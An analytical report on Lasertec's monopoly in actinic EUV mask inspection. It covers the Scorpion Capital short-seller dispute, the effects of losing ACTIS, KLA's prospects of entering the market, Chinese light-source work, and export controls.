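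A fab can avoid having to inspect through pellicles by using masks without them, and many have done so. Lasertec described its earlier DUV machine, released in 2018, as widely used for such masks. Without pellicles, a fab has to inspect its masks more often, because any particle that reaches a mask can print on the wafer. Makers of field-sized AI processors have the most to lose from such a particle, so they have more reason than most to want pellicles and a machine that can inspect through them.

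Masks that carry a single large chip are also hard to inspect with DUV machines, because they need die-to-database inspection, which compares an image of the mask with one calculated from the design data. The DUV image is blurred, and small errors in the calculation can look like defects. *Applicability of e-beam mask inspection to EUV mask production*, an early study of electron-beam inspection, warned that this might make single-chip masks impossible to inspect at around 193 nm. Suppliers have since reduced the problem with machine learning. KLA's mask-shop machines can do die-to-database inspection, and TSMC has been developing its own software to do it with images from the X9ULTRA.

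Print checks have the same problem. Every field on the wafer is printed from the same mask, so a defect that prints appears in all of them, and comparing fields won't reveal it. The fab must compare the wafer with the design data or with a wafer it knows to be good. A wafer printed when the mask was clean works well for finding particles that have landed on the mask since. A new mask has no such wafer, so the fab must use design data or a wafer printed from a duplicate mask. According to KLA's *Reticle Qualification*, the company's Agera print-check system and its Teron SL machines both handle single-chip masks.

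### What suppliers and customers claim

KLA calls mask inspection plus print checks "a comprehensive solution" that limits yield risk "at optimal cost", while Lasertec's engineers call ACTIS essential. Each company is promoting its own products. KLA has also worked on its own actinic machine, which suggests that it saw some value in the technology.

TSMC's engineers have published support for both positions. In *Actinic inspection improvement and application in high volume manufacturing for N3 node* (2024), Chang, Tseng and colleagues said actinic inspection had "enabled" volume production of 5 nm and 3 nm chips, and that inspecting through pellicles let fabs keep masks in service longer. Lasertec's Hiroki Miyai was a co-author, which may have influenced the wording. The engineers who tested the X9ULTRA in 2023, by contrast, treated DUV inspection as good enough for much 3 nm work and emphasised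 the expense of actinic machines. TSMC most likely uses both, keeping the actinic machines for masks and defects that DUV handles badly.

Lasertec's sales pattern also suggests that many fabs long managed without ACTIS. In late 2025 the company said it had met initial demand from mask shops and expected demand from fabs to grow in 2026, according to Investing.com's *Lasertec reports strong Q1 results, exceeding market expectations*. Lasertec promoted its new fab model, the A200HiT, partly as a way to reduce inspection costs, so price had probably kept some fabs from buying ACTIS.

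### The Scorpion Capital dispute

Scorpion Capital alleged on 5 June 2024 that ACTIS didn't work properly. If that were true, losing the machine would hardly matter. Scorpion is a short seller, which bets that a company's share price will fall, so it stood to profit if investors believed its report.

The short seller Scorpion Capital called the light source in Lasertec's ACTIS machine "fatally flawed" and the newer A300 "a hoax", according to *Short-seller Scorpion Capital accuses Japan's most actively traded company* (Sloan, 2024). It also claimed that TSMC had stopped buying Lasertec's EUV machines out of frustration, and accused Lasertec of inflating its profits, partly by overvaluing its inventory. Lasertec's shares closed 7.5% lower that day, according to *Short Seller Targets Japan's Lasertec After Its Epic Rally (2)* (Bloomberg Tax, 2024).

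Lasertec's *Statement Regarding Some Report in Circulation* (2024) denied improper accounting but didn't address the claims about ACTIS. Lasertec commissioned an independent investigation, which found no irregularities in its inventory of unfinished machines, the focus of the accounting allegations. GMT Research's *Lasertec Corp. (6920 JP)* (2024) concluded that the allegations were "not proven". But GMT shared Scorpion's concern about high inventory and falling advance payments from customers, which it thought probably meant weaker demand than expected.

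Engineering papers provide some evidence of whether the machines worked, which neither the investigation nor GMT's verdict shows. Todoroki, Gondaira and colleagues, at Lasertec, wrote in December 2023 that many ACTIS machines were running stably at customers' sites with the URASHIMA light source. Chang and colleagues, at TSMC, described continuing work to reduce vibration in the source's spinning tin container and keep the tin stable. The source evidently had problems, but TSMC was using it in production and improving it.

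Order figures are harder to interpret:

| Year to June | New orders | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ¥272.8 billion | Record high |
| 2025 | ¥105.2 billion | Down 61.4%, mainly because of weak ACTIS orders |
| 2026 | ¥237.5 billion | Recovery led by ACTIS and MATRICS |

Quartr's *Lasertec (6920) Q4 2025 earnings summary* attributed the fall in 2025 mainly to ACTIS. The fall is equally consistent with Scorpion's claim that TSMC had stopped ordering and with mask shops having bought all the machines they needed for the time being. Sales to TSMC don't show whether it had stopped ordering. An undated customer breakdown in Envalith's *Lasertec Corporation* matches Lasertec's total sales for the year to June 2025 and gives TSMC's share as ¥66.1 billion, only slightly below the roughly ¥68 billion of the year before. But those sales could include machines TSMC had ordered earlier, as well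 as services and other products.

The recovery in 2026 is stronger evidence. Quartr reported that it was especially marked for ACTIS and MATRICS. Chipmakers that had used ACTIS for several years would be unlikely to order more if its light source were fatally flawed. Later events don't support Scorpion's claim that ACTIS was fundamentally defective, though Scorpion may have been right that the machine was troublesome and that orders would weaken.

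### How a cutoff would affect production

Losing ACTIS would slow the introduction of new chips and lower yields, but it would not stop EUV production. Chipmakers could keep using existing masks, checking those without pellicles with DUV inspection and the rest with print checks. They would immediately run short of machine time, since KLA would need time to build extra machines and every additional print check would occupy a scanner.

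New designs would be affected more. Suppose a processor needs twenty EUV masks and each requires one three-day print assessment. The assessments would add three days if the fab ran them all in parallel, or sixty if it could run only one at a time. Either delay is tolerable for a product that stays on sale for years, though repairing and retesting a mask would add more time.

Missed defects could do more harm than the extra checks. If, again for illustration, the chance of an undetected fatal defect rose from 1% to 3% per mask, the chance that all twenty masks are free of such defects would fall from 82% to 54%. In nearly half of cases, the first wafers would then be printed with at least one bad mask. If the chip fills the whole field, none of those wafers would yield a working chip, so the fab would almost certainly notice and could then repair or replace the mask. It would still lose the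 wafers and the time spent on them, which could reach several months if nobody found the fault until the chips were finished and tested.

TSMC makes most current AI processors on its 5 nm and 3 nm processes, where DUV inspection has a published record. There is much less evidence for finer patterns and high-NA scanners. DUV machines may work less well there, and smaller features also make printed errors harder to find on the wafer, so a chipmaker without ACTIS would probably fall further behind with each new generation.

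## Could KLA or a Chinese firm end the monopoly, and how soon?

KLA probably could end the monopoly, and might have a machine on sale around 2030 if its customers committed to buying it. Chinese firms are developing suitable light sources but will probably need until the early or mid-2030s to build a whole inspection machine. Both dates are rough estimates, based mainly on how long Lasertec took to develop its machine.

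### KLA's first attempt

KLA was developing an actinic machine for patterned masks at least six years before Lasertec released one. In October 2013, *Advanced Mask Inspection Technologies for 22 nm and Beyond* (Yamamoto, Inderhees and Wack, 2013) called actinic inspection "a must" for producing EUV chips in volume, citing phase defects, contamination, speed and the need to inspect through pellicles. Lasertec makes much the same case today. KLA's programme, called 7xx, aimed to inspect a mask in two to five hours and to be ready for the 7 nm generation. But KLA was also improving a cheaper alternative, DUV inspection. The same presentation promoted its DUV machine, the Teron 630, which could already find the defects that mattered in one dense test pattern.

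In April 2015 KLA, then named KLA-Tencor, announced that it would cut up to a tenth of its workforce, about 600 jobs. Weak demand for the actinic machine was one reason, according to *KLA-Tencor cuts back EUV investment* (2015). "We built that tool and there is not a market for it," the chief executive, Rick Wallace, told investors. He explained that fabs buy wafer inspection machines whichever kind of lithography they use, but this machine was useful only for EUV masks, and customers would not commit to it. He suggested that either chipmakers expected to manage with other inspection machines or EUV would not reach volume production.

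EUV reached volume production three and a half years later. But Wallace's other explanation was also partly right, because Samsung started production without a commercial actinic scanner for patterned masks.

G. Dan Hutcheson, an analyst at TechInsights, was harsher in *EUV is changing Fab Economics. The Forecasting Problem*, a commentary from around 2022. He wrote that KLA had chosen not to develop the machine chipmakers wanted and had recommended print checks instead. Lasertec's ACTIS was by then booked into the following year. Hutcheson thought KLA had taken a large risk, because its long dominance of mask inspection had helped it win the far more lucrative market for wafer inspection.

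Wallace said KLA had built the tool, while Hutcheson said KLA chose not to develop one. Most likely KLA built a development machine and declined to turn it into a product. *Enabling EUVL high-volume manufacturing with actinic patterned mask inspection* (2020) describes more than twenty years of industry calls for such a tool, but chipmakers were much slower to place orders. Lasertec kept working on its tool while demand was uncertain and was the only supplier when orders came.

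### Has KLA tried again?

In June 2024 Sloan reported in Fortune that KLA was said to be planning an EUV inspection machine, which could be a roughly like-for-like replacement for Lasertec's. Fortune corrected the article the next day to clarify that KLA had not yet released the machine.

KLA's annual report for the year to June 2025, published with its *2025 Letter to Stockholders* (2025), names Lasertec as a competitor but lists no actinic machine among KLA's mask products. KLA's product page, *Reticle Manufacturing*, doesn't list one either. No sale of an actinic machine by KLA had become public by early December 2026, though a trial machine at a customer's site might not appear in a product list.

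KLA can afford to challenge Lasertec's monopoly. Its revenue in the year to June 2026 was $13.58 billion, according to I-Connect007, or about nine times Lasertec's at ¥150 to the dollar. It also has decades of experience with the stages, detectors and software that any mask inspector needs.

Lasertec's blank inspector took six years from the start of the joint research programme to release, and the first ACTIS followed two years later. KLA can build on its earlier work, although some of the people who did it have probably left. If it restarted in 2024 and needed five or six years, it would have a product in 2029 or 2030. Chipmakers would then have to test the machine on their own masks before relying on it.

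### Is there room for two suppliers?

The market may be too small to reward a second entrant. Suppose chipmakers and mask shops spend ¥100 billion a year on actinic mask inspectors, and KLA wins a third of that at a 30% profit margin. (That is below Lasertec's overall margin, because customers with two suppliers could bargain.) KLA would earn ¥10 billion a year and need seven years to recoup a ¥70 billion development programme.

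Demand is also erratic. When ACTIS orders slumped in the year to June 2025, Lasertec could keep filling earlier orders, and its backlog was still ¥315.9 billion at the end of that year, according to Quartr. A newcomer launching its first machine in such a year would have had no earlier orders to fill.

The market seems to be growing. Nikon (2026), which sells EUV-related components, told investors that mask shops used to provide most of the demand for mask inspection systems, but that this changed as chipmakers began to use them in chip production. A fab that rechecks its masks throughout their working lives could need several machines.

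Customers could also remove the uncertainty that deterred KLA in 2015. Intel, TSMC and Samsung did something similar for EUV scanners in 2012, when they bought shares in ASML and helped pay for its research. They have little reason to do the same for KLA while Lasertec keeps delivering, but a Japanese threat to withhold ACTIS would give them one.

### Larger masks

A change of mask format could give KLA its best opening. In September 2026, ASML and TSMC announced a plan to move the industry from 6-inch to 12-inch EUV masks, according to Evertiq's *ASML, TSMC to advance transition to large-format EUV photomasks* (2026). Shilov (2026) reported in *TSMC, Samsung, and Intel shore up support with ASML* that Intel and Samsung also back the change. The new masks would measure 6 by 12 inches and would let high-NA scanners print a large processor without joining two exposures.

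The extra length is needed because high-NA scanners shrink the pattern more in one direction. Printing today's full field requires a mask pattern of 104 by 264 mm, which fits on a 12-inch mask (about 305 mm long) but not on a 6-inch one (152 mm).

TSMC intends to start volume production with high-NA scanners in 2030, using 6-inch masks at first. It plans a pilot line for larger masks by 2031 and full readiness by 2033 (Huang, 2026, *TSMC, ASML's 2031 photomask target*).

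No current ACTIS machine could accept a mask twice as long, because the new format needs a longer stage, a bigger vacuum chamber and new handling equipment. The mask also has twice the area, so inspecting it at today's speed would take twice as long. Much of the inspection will be die-to-database, because many of these masks will carry one large chip.

Lasertec and KLA would both have to build new machines for the new mask size, and TSMC would choose between them at about the time KLA could be ready. Lasertec would still start ahead because it could reuse its light source, optics and software, and it has years of results from customers' masks. Existing scanners will keep using 6-inch masks, so the current ACTIS machines would still be useful.

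### Allied control after a KLA machine

A successful KLA machine would end Lasertec's monopoly, and with it Japan's ability to block the supply of these machines by itself. A buyer refused by one country could buy from the other, so a ban would work only if the US and Japan both enforced it. The two governments already agree on keeping EUV equipment from China, and as long as they keep to that policy, a KLA machine would not give China a supplier.

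If KLA entered the market, Japan and the United States might not agree on conditions for TSMC, Samsung or Intel. Japan alone could no longer put much pressure on those companies, because KLA could replace any machines Japan withheld. The United States would gain a supplier under its own jurisdiction.

US control of KLA also has a weak point, because the company manufactures in Singapore, Israel and several other countries as well as the United States. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* quotes Wallace telling investors in 2020 that new US restrictions appeared to affect only the tools KLA made in California. Gregory Allen, who wrote the paper, compared the three largest US toolmakers' equipment sales to China with total US exports of such equipment to China. Sales were 1.1 times exports in 2016 and 3.1 times in 2024, which suggests the companies began shipping more from other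 countries. US rules would therefore have to cover KLA's actinic machine wherever KLA built it.

### Chinese light sources and lensless imaging

Chinese work on EUV inspection is at an early stage. An August 2026 trade survey, 钛媒体's *国产量检测要开始用EUV了* ("Chinese inspection and metrology are starting to use EUV"), describes several start-ups, most of them founded between 2023 and 2025 and working on light sources. It mentions no Chinese machine that can scan a whole patterned mask in a fab.

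Langdao, founded in 2024 on research from Tsinghua University, makes EUV light by firing a laser at tin. It offers sources for both inspection and lithography, and appears to be the company that showed a 15 W source in October. Yunqi Jiyao, founded in 2025, is developing compact plasma sources and has raised money from a fund linked to SMIC. Huaxin Jiguang's founder, Lin Nan, worked for years in ASML's research department.

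Other groups use high-harmonic generation. They fire extremely short laser pulses into a noble gas, whose atoms emit light at multiples of the laser's frequency. The equipment fits on a table and produces a narrow, orderly beam like a laser's, but its power is only milliwatts to watts.

Such a beam suits lensless imaging, which could spare China some of the precision mirrors that have held back its prototype scanner. The machine shines a small spot of EUV light on the mask, and a detector records the pattern of reflected and scattered light. If *P* describes the incoming light and *O* the mask, the detector measures

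*I* = |F(*P* × *O*)|²,

where F is a Fourier transform, the mathematical operation that connects an image with its diffraction pattern. The detector records the brightness of the light but loses its phase. A computer recovers the phase by searching for one image of the mask that fits the patterns from many overlapping spots. Because the method recovers phase, it can reveal phase defects directly.

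The difficulty with lensless inspection is speed. According to the 钛媒体 survey, the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland aims for its lensless tool, RESCAN, to find defects smaller than 10 nm across a whole mask in seven hours. A full mask pattern measures 104 by 132 mm, or 13,728 mm². If each spot adds a new area of 10 by 10 micrometres (an illustrative figure), a full scan needs 137 million diffraction patterns, and the detector must record about 5,400 per second to finish in seven hours.

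Researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan have proposed a way around this. Their system would quickly scan a moving mask for unusual scattering, then use lensless imaging only on the spots that look suspicious. The survey gives no inspection time, so it is hard to tell how close the method is to industrial use.

The survey also describes other obstacles. Sources that fire a laser at tin droplets need droplets whose diameters vary by less than half a micrometre and whose positions stay steady to within one micrometre. Power, lifetime and stability need to improve, and turning a laboratory machine into a production tool takes years of trials with scanners, photoresists and wafer processes.

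Those trials are especially difficult for China. Engineers calibrate an inspection machine by comparing the defects it finds on a mask with the errors that appear on printed wafers, and China has no production EUV scanner to print those wafers. Research exposures could provide some of the data, but a machine meant for a fab would probably need the Chinese scanner to work first.

### Inspection sources and scanner sources

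A scanner source needs high total power because the scanner has to expose a large area of wafer every second. An inspection source needs high brightness, meaning a lot of power from a small area into a narrow range of angles, because inspection optics image a tiny patch of the mask and can only use light from a limited area and angle. Extra mirrors can't increase a source's brightness, because focusing light into a smaller spot spreads it over wider angles.

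The table compares two hypothetical sources that emit over the same angles. Both feed optics that accept light from an area of only 0.004 mm², about the size of the plasma in Lasertec's URASHIMA source.

| | Large plasma | Small plasma |
|---|---|---|
| Total EUV power | 100 W | 1 W |
| Emitting area | 1 mm² | 0.004 mm² |
| Power per mm² | 100 W | 250 W |
| Power the optics can use | 0.4 W | 1 W |

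The small source has a hundredth of the power but gives the inspection tool two and a half times as much usable light. More power can be a drawback because it heats the pellicle. Todoroki and colleagues cited this heating as a reason for developing URASHIMA.

A weak Chinese source may therefore be enough for inspection, but only if it is also small and stable. Work on tin plasmas, debris control and EUV mirrors for a scanner also applies to inspection. Inspection work is less useful for building a scanner, which also needs an enormous laser. Trumpf, the German company that supplies ASML's lasers, says its EUV technology took more than 40 years of research and development, including over 20 years of work with ASML (Kuo 2026, *Trumpf builds EUV moat with 40 years of chip tech*). High-harmonic sources are even further from the power a scanner needs.

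If China builds a production scanner, it will probably already have light sources good enough for mask inspection, so the controls on scanners and on inspection tools would tend to fail within a few years of each other. Any further delay would come from the rest of the inspection machine, especially its stage and defect-finding software. Lasertec has been building automated mask inspectors since 1976.

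Lasertec took eight years to go from joint research to the first ACTIS. At the same pace, Chinese start-ups founded in 2024 or 2025 would have a machine in 2032 or 2033. They know the idea works and may have generous state support, but they lack Lasertec's access to leading chipmakers.

A first Chinese EUV fab could also accept a slow machine. If it had 50 EUV masks in use and inspected each one weekly, at seven hours a mask, it would need 350 hours of inspection a week. Three machines could provide that even if they were down 30% of the time.

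### Do export controls speed up Chinese substitutes?

Critics argue that export controls push China to replace foreign machines and deprive Western firms of revenue they could spend on research. Allen's CSIS paper provides some evidence for the first claim. Chinese leaders treated the 2018 US action against the telecoms company ZTE as a turning point. The memory-chip maker YMTC assigned more than 800 people to removing American technology from its supply chain in 2019, before any significant US controls applied to it.

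Allen nevertheless rejects the broader argument. A Chinese industrial roadmap published in 2015 already called for domestic EUV scanners by 2030, and Chinese firms came to dominate solar-cell equipment without US export controls to spur them. Chinese firms supplied only 9.6% of the chipmaking equipment that customers in China bought in 2023 by CSIS's count, or about 15% by another estimate. Their research spending grew quickly both before and after the controls, but more slowly after 2021. Allen suggests that the later rules made foreign parts and expertise harder to get when China already wanted its own machines almost as much as it could.

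His data are inconclusive. He acknowledges that Chinese fabs were stockpiling foreign machines, which could have held back domestic suppliers for a time, and that the figures exclude Huawei's equipment subsidiaries. The data also end in 2024.

For EUV mask inspection, Allen's side has the better case. An export ban helps local suppliers most when it leaves them customers who would otherwise have bought the foreign machine. China has no commercial EUV fabs, so the ban on ACTIS leaves Chinese developers almost no such customers. Their support comes mainly from the state and from investors betting on a future scanner. Selling ACTIS to China would mainly give Chinese engineers a machine to reverse-engineer.

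Restrictions on DUV mask inspectors could help Chinese firms develop an EUV inspector sooner. Chinese fabs use DUV inspectors every day, so a ban would give domestic suppliers paying customers and practice in building stages and defect-finding software. Some of that experience would apply to EUV inspectors.

Export controls on machines also do little to stop expertise from spreading. Engineers can legally change employers, as Lin did, and some have stolen information. The Dutch newspaper NRC reported in 2023 that a former ASML employee who had taken trade secrets was working for Huawei. A competitor could also learn a good deal from Lasertec's suppliers and contractors without hiring anyone from Lasertec.
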